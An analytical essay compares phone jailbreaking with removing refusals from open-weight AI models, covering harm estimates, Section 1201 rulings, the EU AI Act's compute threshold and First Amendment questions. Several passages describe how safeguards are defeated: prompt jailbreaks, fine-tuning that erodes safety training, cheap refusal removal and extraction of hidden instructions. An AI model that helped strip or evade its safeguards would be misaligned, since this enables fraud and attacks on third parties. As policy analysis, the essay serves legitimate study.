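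The evidence about weapons is weaker than the evidence about hacking. After a demonstration of modified models for members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said people could use such software to build weapons of mass destruction. A demonstration can show that a model will answer a dangerous question. To measure how much the model adds to the risk, researchers would also have to show that the answer was correct, that the person asking could act on it, and that other sources would not have been as useful.

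### Why the number of users is a poor guide

Modified models probably account for a small share of open-weight use, as jailbroken phones did of iPhones. That doesn't mean modified models cause little harm.

Suppose a million people jailbreak their phones and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100. Suppose also that 10,000 people use a modified AI model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a billion dollars of damage to others. The expected losses are:

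Phones: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × $100 = $100,000

AI models: 10,000 × 1/100,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000,000

The AI model has one hundredth as many users and a thousand times the expected loss.

About 1,000 phone owners would lose money, so the problem would soon be obvious and fairly easy to measure. With the AI model, there is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody would cause any damage. Someone who compared the records of the two groups would most likely conclude that the phones were more dangerous.

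The absence of a known disaster from modified models is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe. The example is not evidence that they are dangerous, because it depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If each user's chance of causing the billion-dollar loss were 1 in 100 million, the expected loss would fall to $100,000, the same as for the phones.

Fraud would probably produce many smaller losses. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use retrained open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. Banks and police could count the victims, but they would find it much harder to establish which model had written the messages or whether anyone had removed its refusals.

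## What the law on phone jailbreaking settles for AI models

US law lets people jailbreak their phones under an exemption from a copyright rule. The exemption isn't a general approval for removing restrictions from anything a person owns, and copyright law has little to do with protecting people from fraud or companies from hacking. The exemption is relevant to AI models only if the copyright rule applies to them, and the rule probably doesn't apply to most downloaded models.

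### A ban with temporary exemptions

Congress enacted Section 1201 in 1998 because digital technology let people make and distribute near-perfect copies on a vast scale. The section bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the person does nothing else wrong. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) gives the example of an MRI machine whose software has a digital lock. A hospital could break the law by bypassing the lock to repair its own machine.

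The Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption must show that the ban stops them, or probably will, from using copyrighted works in ways that do not infringe copyright. Mere inconvenience is not enough, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010), which announced the phone exemption.

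These exemptions cover the act of bypassing a lock. A separate part of Section 1201 bans supplying the tools, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban. EFF therefore warned in its guide to the 2010 decision that the exemption did not protect people who make or distribute jailbreaking software. The U.S. Copyright Office (2018) noted in a later round that an exemption is also no defence against other copyright claims.

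So of the two groups in premise 2, the law cleared the many owners who ran a jailbreak but not the few skilled people who made it.

### Why the Copyright Office allowed phone jailbreaking

EFF asked for the phone exemption in a proceeding that began in October 2008, three months after the App Store opened. The Librarian of Congress granted it on 27 July 2010, three years after the first jailbreaks. Jailbreaking had already become common without the exemption, so the legality of modifying AI models may also be a poor guide to how many people will do it.

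The decision also concerned the signature check of the App Store era, which the Register found controlled access to the phone's firmware. She did not consider whether the simpler obstacles that people got past on the first iPhone in 2007 would have counted as a lock.

EFF argued for three reasons that jailbreaking did not infringe Apple's copyright. Some jailbreaks only added software, much like installing a printer driver on a computer, so Apple's licence might allow them. The law also lets people who own a copy of a program adapt it for their own machine. Finally, EFF argued that jailbreaking was fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent.

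Apple replied that its checks protected customers as well as the company, and that a modified operating system was an unauthorised new version of Apple's work. It said buyers only licensed the phone's software, so they had no owner's right to adapt it. Apple also told the Office that Congress had already written a specific exception for making programs work together, and that EFF was really attacking Apple's business choices.

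The Register rejected EFF's first argument, finding that Apple's contract did not authorise modification. She could not tell whether buyers owned their copies of the software, because the contract was unclear and the courts disagreed about similar cases. The exemption therefore depended on fair use, which has four factors.

The first factor, the purpose of the use, favored jailbreakers because owners were changing their own phones for private, noncommercial reasons, which the Register called "innocuous at worst and beneficial at best". The second, the nature of the work, also favored them because operating systems are functional and people customarily run other companies' programs on them. The third, how much of the work someone uses, counted slightly against jailbreakers because they kept almost all of Apple's firmware, although a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more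 than 8 million.

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work. People had to acquire an iPhone before they could jailbreak it, so Apple was not losing sales of its firmware. Apple feared harm to its reputation and to the integrity of what it called the iPhone's "ecosystem", but the Register concluded that copyright law was not meant to prevent that kind of harm.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency the Register must consult, opposed the exemption. It thought jailbreaking might discourage innovation as easily as encourage it, and that policy arguments belonged with Congress and other regulators. The Register replied that she was deciding only whether Section 1201 could be used against jailbreakers, "without prejudice to any other legal or regulatory authority" that might restrict them.

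The exemption covered only phones, and only for running lawfully obtained programs, so it did not help owners who wanted pirated apps. By 2024, similar exemptions covered tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers.

### The 2024 decision on AI research

The Office considered AI models directly five proceedings later. Researchers wanted an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other faults without fear of a lawsuit. Their supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security interests, and a group of academics. Film, music and software trade groups opposed the exemption, partly because they feared its wording could cover DVD players.

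Perlmutter (2024), by then the Register, advised against the exemption in *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, mainly because the researchers did not seem to need it. She limited her analysis to services that run on a vendor's computers, such as ChatGPT. The researchers had given no example of Section 1201 hindering work on downloadable models. Their evidence suggested that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's models because researchers who had the weights could test them without risking an account ban.

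The researchers identified three obstacles on hosted services: account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and safeguards against harmful answers. Perlmutter agreed that a login system is a classic access control. But someone who opens a new account after a ban is still using a valid login, and most courts that had considered the question did not treat that as circumvention. Someone who waits before sending another request is complying with the rate limit.

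Perlmutter's treatment of safeguards matters more for modified models. The statute covers a measure that, in its ordinary operation, requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password does this, but she found that external filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not, because models already answer an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts. It was also uncertain what the safeguards would block. In one study the researchers had cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to get past them.

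Even if such safeguards were access controls, she doubted that prompt jailbreaks circumvented them. The model appeared to process a cleverly worded prompt the same way as any other, and the user did not remove or disable anything. She distinguished prompt jailbreaking from phone jailbreaking, in which the owner gains access to an operating system to install software that could not otherwise run.

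Perlmutter also discussed fine-tuning, which does change the weights. One study had shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, sometimes by accident. She thought safety training was unlikely to count as an effective control when harmless retraining could undo it by accident.

NTIA disagreed with the Register about one technique. In its view, a researcher who used a prompt jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumventing a lock, because the vendor had trained the model not to reveal them. NTIA therefore supported the exemption, which the Register opposed. In 2010, NTIA had opposed the exemption for phones, which the Register supported.

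The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the denial good news because it clarified that common research methods do not by themselves violate Section 1201. Perlmutter had worried that granting the exemption might suggest that anyone outside it was breaking the law.

Perlmutter's conclusions are limited as a precedent because they rest on the evidence that a few petitioners submitted, and a court could read the statute differently. She called the AI research valuable and probably noninfringing, so the denial was not a judgment that it lacked value.

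### The proceeding now under way

Phone jailbreaking is likely to stay lawful under Section 1201 during the next exemption period, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the Register of Copyrights announced that she intended to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*).

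The Office has grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Gayed names six of the classes: captioning, playing discs, removing viewing-tracking software from smart televisions, two concerning video games, and repair. None of these six concerns AI models, but the other four could include an AI proposal.

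One of the renewals covers an exemption that lets nonprofit academic researchers bypass locks to analyse large collections of texts and films. After publishers raised the exemption's use, the Office confirmed that these researchers may rely on it to compile training data for AI models. This allows access to works used to train a model but doesn't give anyone permission to alter a finished model.

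Anyone who petitioned for the right to remove trained refusals would have to show that Section 1201 was stopping them, and the reasoning in the 2024 rulemaking suggests that it isn't.

### Does a refusal lock a downloaded model?

Section 1201 would apply to someone who removes refusal behavior from downloaded weights only if the weights are a protected work, the refusal behavior controls access to that work, and the person bypasses it without the copyright owner's authority. No US court appears to have decided any of these points for an open-weight model.

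Copyright plainly protected the iPhone's firmware, because programmers had written it. Model weights are harder to classify. US copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process sets a model's billions of weights, so nobody chooses them individually. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that weights are largely not copyrightable for this reason. A developer could answer that its staff made creative choices about the design and the training data, or that weights are like a computer program because a computer uses them to produce a result. Perlmutter noted in 2024 that the question remained open.

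Even if the weights are protected, a refusal does not seem to control access to them. It affects only what the model writes when someone runs it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy the file and read every number in it without running the model.

A US appeals court considered a similar issue in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers ran a check that rejected other companies' toner cartridges, and Lexmark claimed the check controlled access to the printer's software. The court disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software from its memory. It compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door. A model's refusals look much the same, since the developer has published the file they supposedly protect.

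A developer would have trouble arguing that the protected work is the answer the model withholds, because that answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it and the developer probably wouldn't own the copyright in it. Sometimes the withheld text belongs to someone else, as when a model has memorised a song and refuses to print the lyrics. Removing the refusal could then help a user infringe the songwriter's copyright, but it's still doubtful that the refusal counts as an access control, for the reasons Perlmutter gave about safety training.

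The legal position also depends on whether the developer has already given permission. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify what they download, whereas Apple's contract did not authorise changes to the iPhone. A developer that has told everyone they may change its weights would struggle to claim that they did so without authority. That claim would be easier to argue under a more restrictive licence, such as Meta's.

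The answer could be quite different for a model supplied only in encrypted form inside a device. Section 1201's definition of circumvention explicitly includes decrypting an encrypted work, and the device's owner could not read the weights without getting past the encryption. This hardware lock would make modifying the model similar to jailbreaking an iPhone, both technically and legally. The owner might then need an exemption, and anyone who supplied a tool for extracting the weights could face the ban that EFF warned jailbreak developers about.

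If a trained refusal in an ordinary open-weight model is not an access control, Section 1201's ban on circumvention tools does not apply to software that removes the refusal. Its developers would then be safer under Section 1201 than the people who wrote iPhone jailbreaks.

### What a licence can still forbid

Section 1201 is only one source of legal liability. When the Copyright Office exempted phone unlocking in 2010, it noted that carriers' contracts still bound their customers. A carrier could sue a customer who had promised not to switch networks, but only for breach of contract.

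A model's licence, such as Meta's for Llama, works similarly. Its reach depends partly on whether the weights are copyrightable. If they are, someone who copies or distributes them outside the licence's terms may be infringing copyright, even without having dealt with Meta. Otherwise, Meta may have only a contract claim against people who accepted its terms, and someone who downloads a modified copy from a redistributor may never have accepted them.

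The fair use argument that succeeded for iPhone owners would also be stronger for some people who modify AI models than for others. Someone who alters a model on a home computer is making private use of a functional product, as the phone owner was. But the producers whom 10a Labs counted publish their altered models, which usually means distributing nearly all of the original weights. Jailbreak developers didn't need to distribute Apple's firmware, because every iPhone owner already had a copy. The Register's finding about private use therefore gives little support to people who publish modified models, and they may have to rely on the model's licence instead.

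Many AI model licences allow modification. Where a licence does not, a developer that wants to enforce it has to find the person responsible, who often uses an anonymous account, and decide that a lawsuit is worth the cost. A developer that gives its model away would also have trouble proving lost sales. Licence terms are likely to influence companies more than hobbyists or criminals, because companies have lawyers and money to lose.

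### A copyright question and a safety question

The 2010 decision supports the view that owners may change the things they have bought, at least for private use. It goes no further, because the Register considered only copyright harms. She set aside Apple's worry about its reputation for that reason. Her published reasoning does not mention Apple's warning that a jailbroken phone might crash a cell tower, so she did not find that warning mistaken.

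The same approach would exclude the most serious objections to modified AI models. If a developer showed that removing a model's refusals would help someone attack a hospital, that would be a strong reason for a law against removing them, but the danger would not affect the market for the developer's copyrighted work. An official applying the 2010 reasoning could accept all the evidence and still have no reason to refuse an exemption.

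Likewise, a ruling that modifying a model violated Section 1201 would not show that the modification was dangerous. The ruling would apply equally to the fraudster and the novelist, and the copyright owner could give either of them permission.

Laws against fraud and computer intrusion already apply to people who use a modified model to commit those crimes. Whether to restrict the modification itself is a matter for laws on AI model safety, and the most developed of these is European.

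### When a modifier becomes responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that trained it. All providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who changes another company's model can become a provider too, so the Act must distinguish major changes from minor ones.

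The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 propose that a modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount, which is higher for the most capable models. The new provider's duties are generally limited to the modification.

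Removing refusals does not come close to this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a modifier would have to retrain it on about 5 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology:

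5 trillion ÷ 300 million ≈ 17,000

Even that retraining, which was meant to restore knowledge, would have to be about 17,000 times larger for the modifier to count as a provider. Most people who remove refusals therefore have none of a provider's duties.

The test is reasonable if the aim is to find people who have effectively built a new model. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, and a hobbyist who trains a model to write in a particular style shouldn't have to do the same paperwork as a large company. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification affects safety. A company that spent heavily on teaching a model Finnish could become a provider, while someone who removed all of a model's refusals for a few dollars would not.

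EU law puts more of the responsibility on the original developer. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for developers of the most capable models to use safeguards that can withstand retraining, taking into account how they release the model. A company planning to publish its weights should therefore expect people to try to remove the refusals. The *TamperBench* results suggest that developers would find it hard to meet that standard with trained refusals alone.

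### American proposals and the First Amendment

California nearly adopted a stricter version of this approach. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither their models nor altered versions of them helped cause catastrophic harm. Someone who retrained such a model would have become responsible as a new developer only if the retraining used an enormous amount of computing power and cost more than $10 million. For a cheap modification, such as removing refusals, the original developer would have remained responsible.

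Critics objected that no developer can control what strangers do with published weights, so the bill would discourage companies from releasing them. Supporters could reply that a company should consider foreseeable changes before releasing weights, because it cannot undo the release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Federal policy in 2026 has focused on what models can do. Executive Order 14409 directed several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to produce classified tests by 1 August. The tests would measure models' hacking ability to determine which are "covered frontier models". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, expected the tests to set the threshold for future restrictions on access to models, and noted that the public had no opportunity to comment.

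The effect of such a threshold on open-weight models would depend on how the agencies test them. If they tested models only as released, a capable model that reliably refused harmful requests could pass, and somebody could remove its refusals soon afterward. Testing models without their refusals would avoid this problem but might prevent the release of models that most people would use harmlessly.

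Either way, a restriction would have to take effect before the weights were public to be effective. The government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 worked within hours because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. A similar order could stop an American company from offering an open-weight model for download, and perhaps make American websites remove it, but it could not disable existing copies. It would also have little direct effect on a Chinese developer such as Z.ai.

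A law against publishing weights, or only modified ones, would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls. People who publish weights could argue that they too are sharing information that others can study and build on.

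The comparison with source code is imperfect because nobody can read billions of weights to learn how someone solved a problem, as a programmer can with source code. Researchers learn from weights by running experiments on them, but most people download a model to use it. A court might therefore treat weights more like a machine than a document.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a Section 1201 case, film studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed. The government could make the same argument about a model that writes working attacks.

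A law against every modified model would be harder to defend in this way. Many refusals concern sexual fiction, insults or political opinions, much of which Americans may lawfully write. A law that allowed only models that refused those subjects would look like a restriction on content, which US courts treat with much more suspicion. A narrower law might cover only models that give substantial help with weapons or computer attacks. But the common methods for removing refusals suppress them in general, so such a law may also forbid the model a novelist wants for a murder scene.
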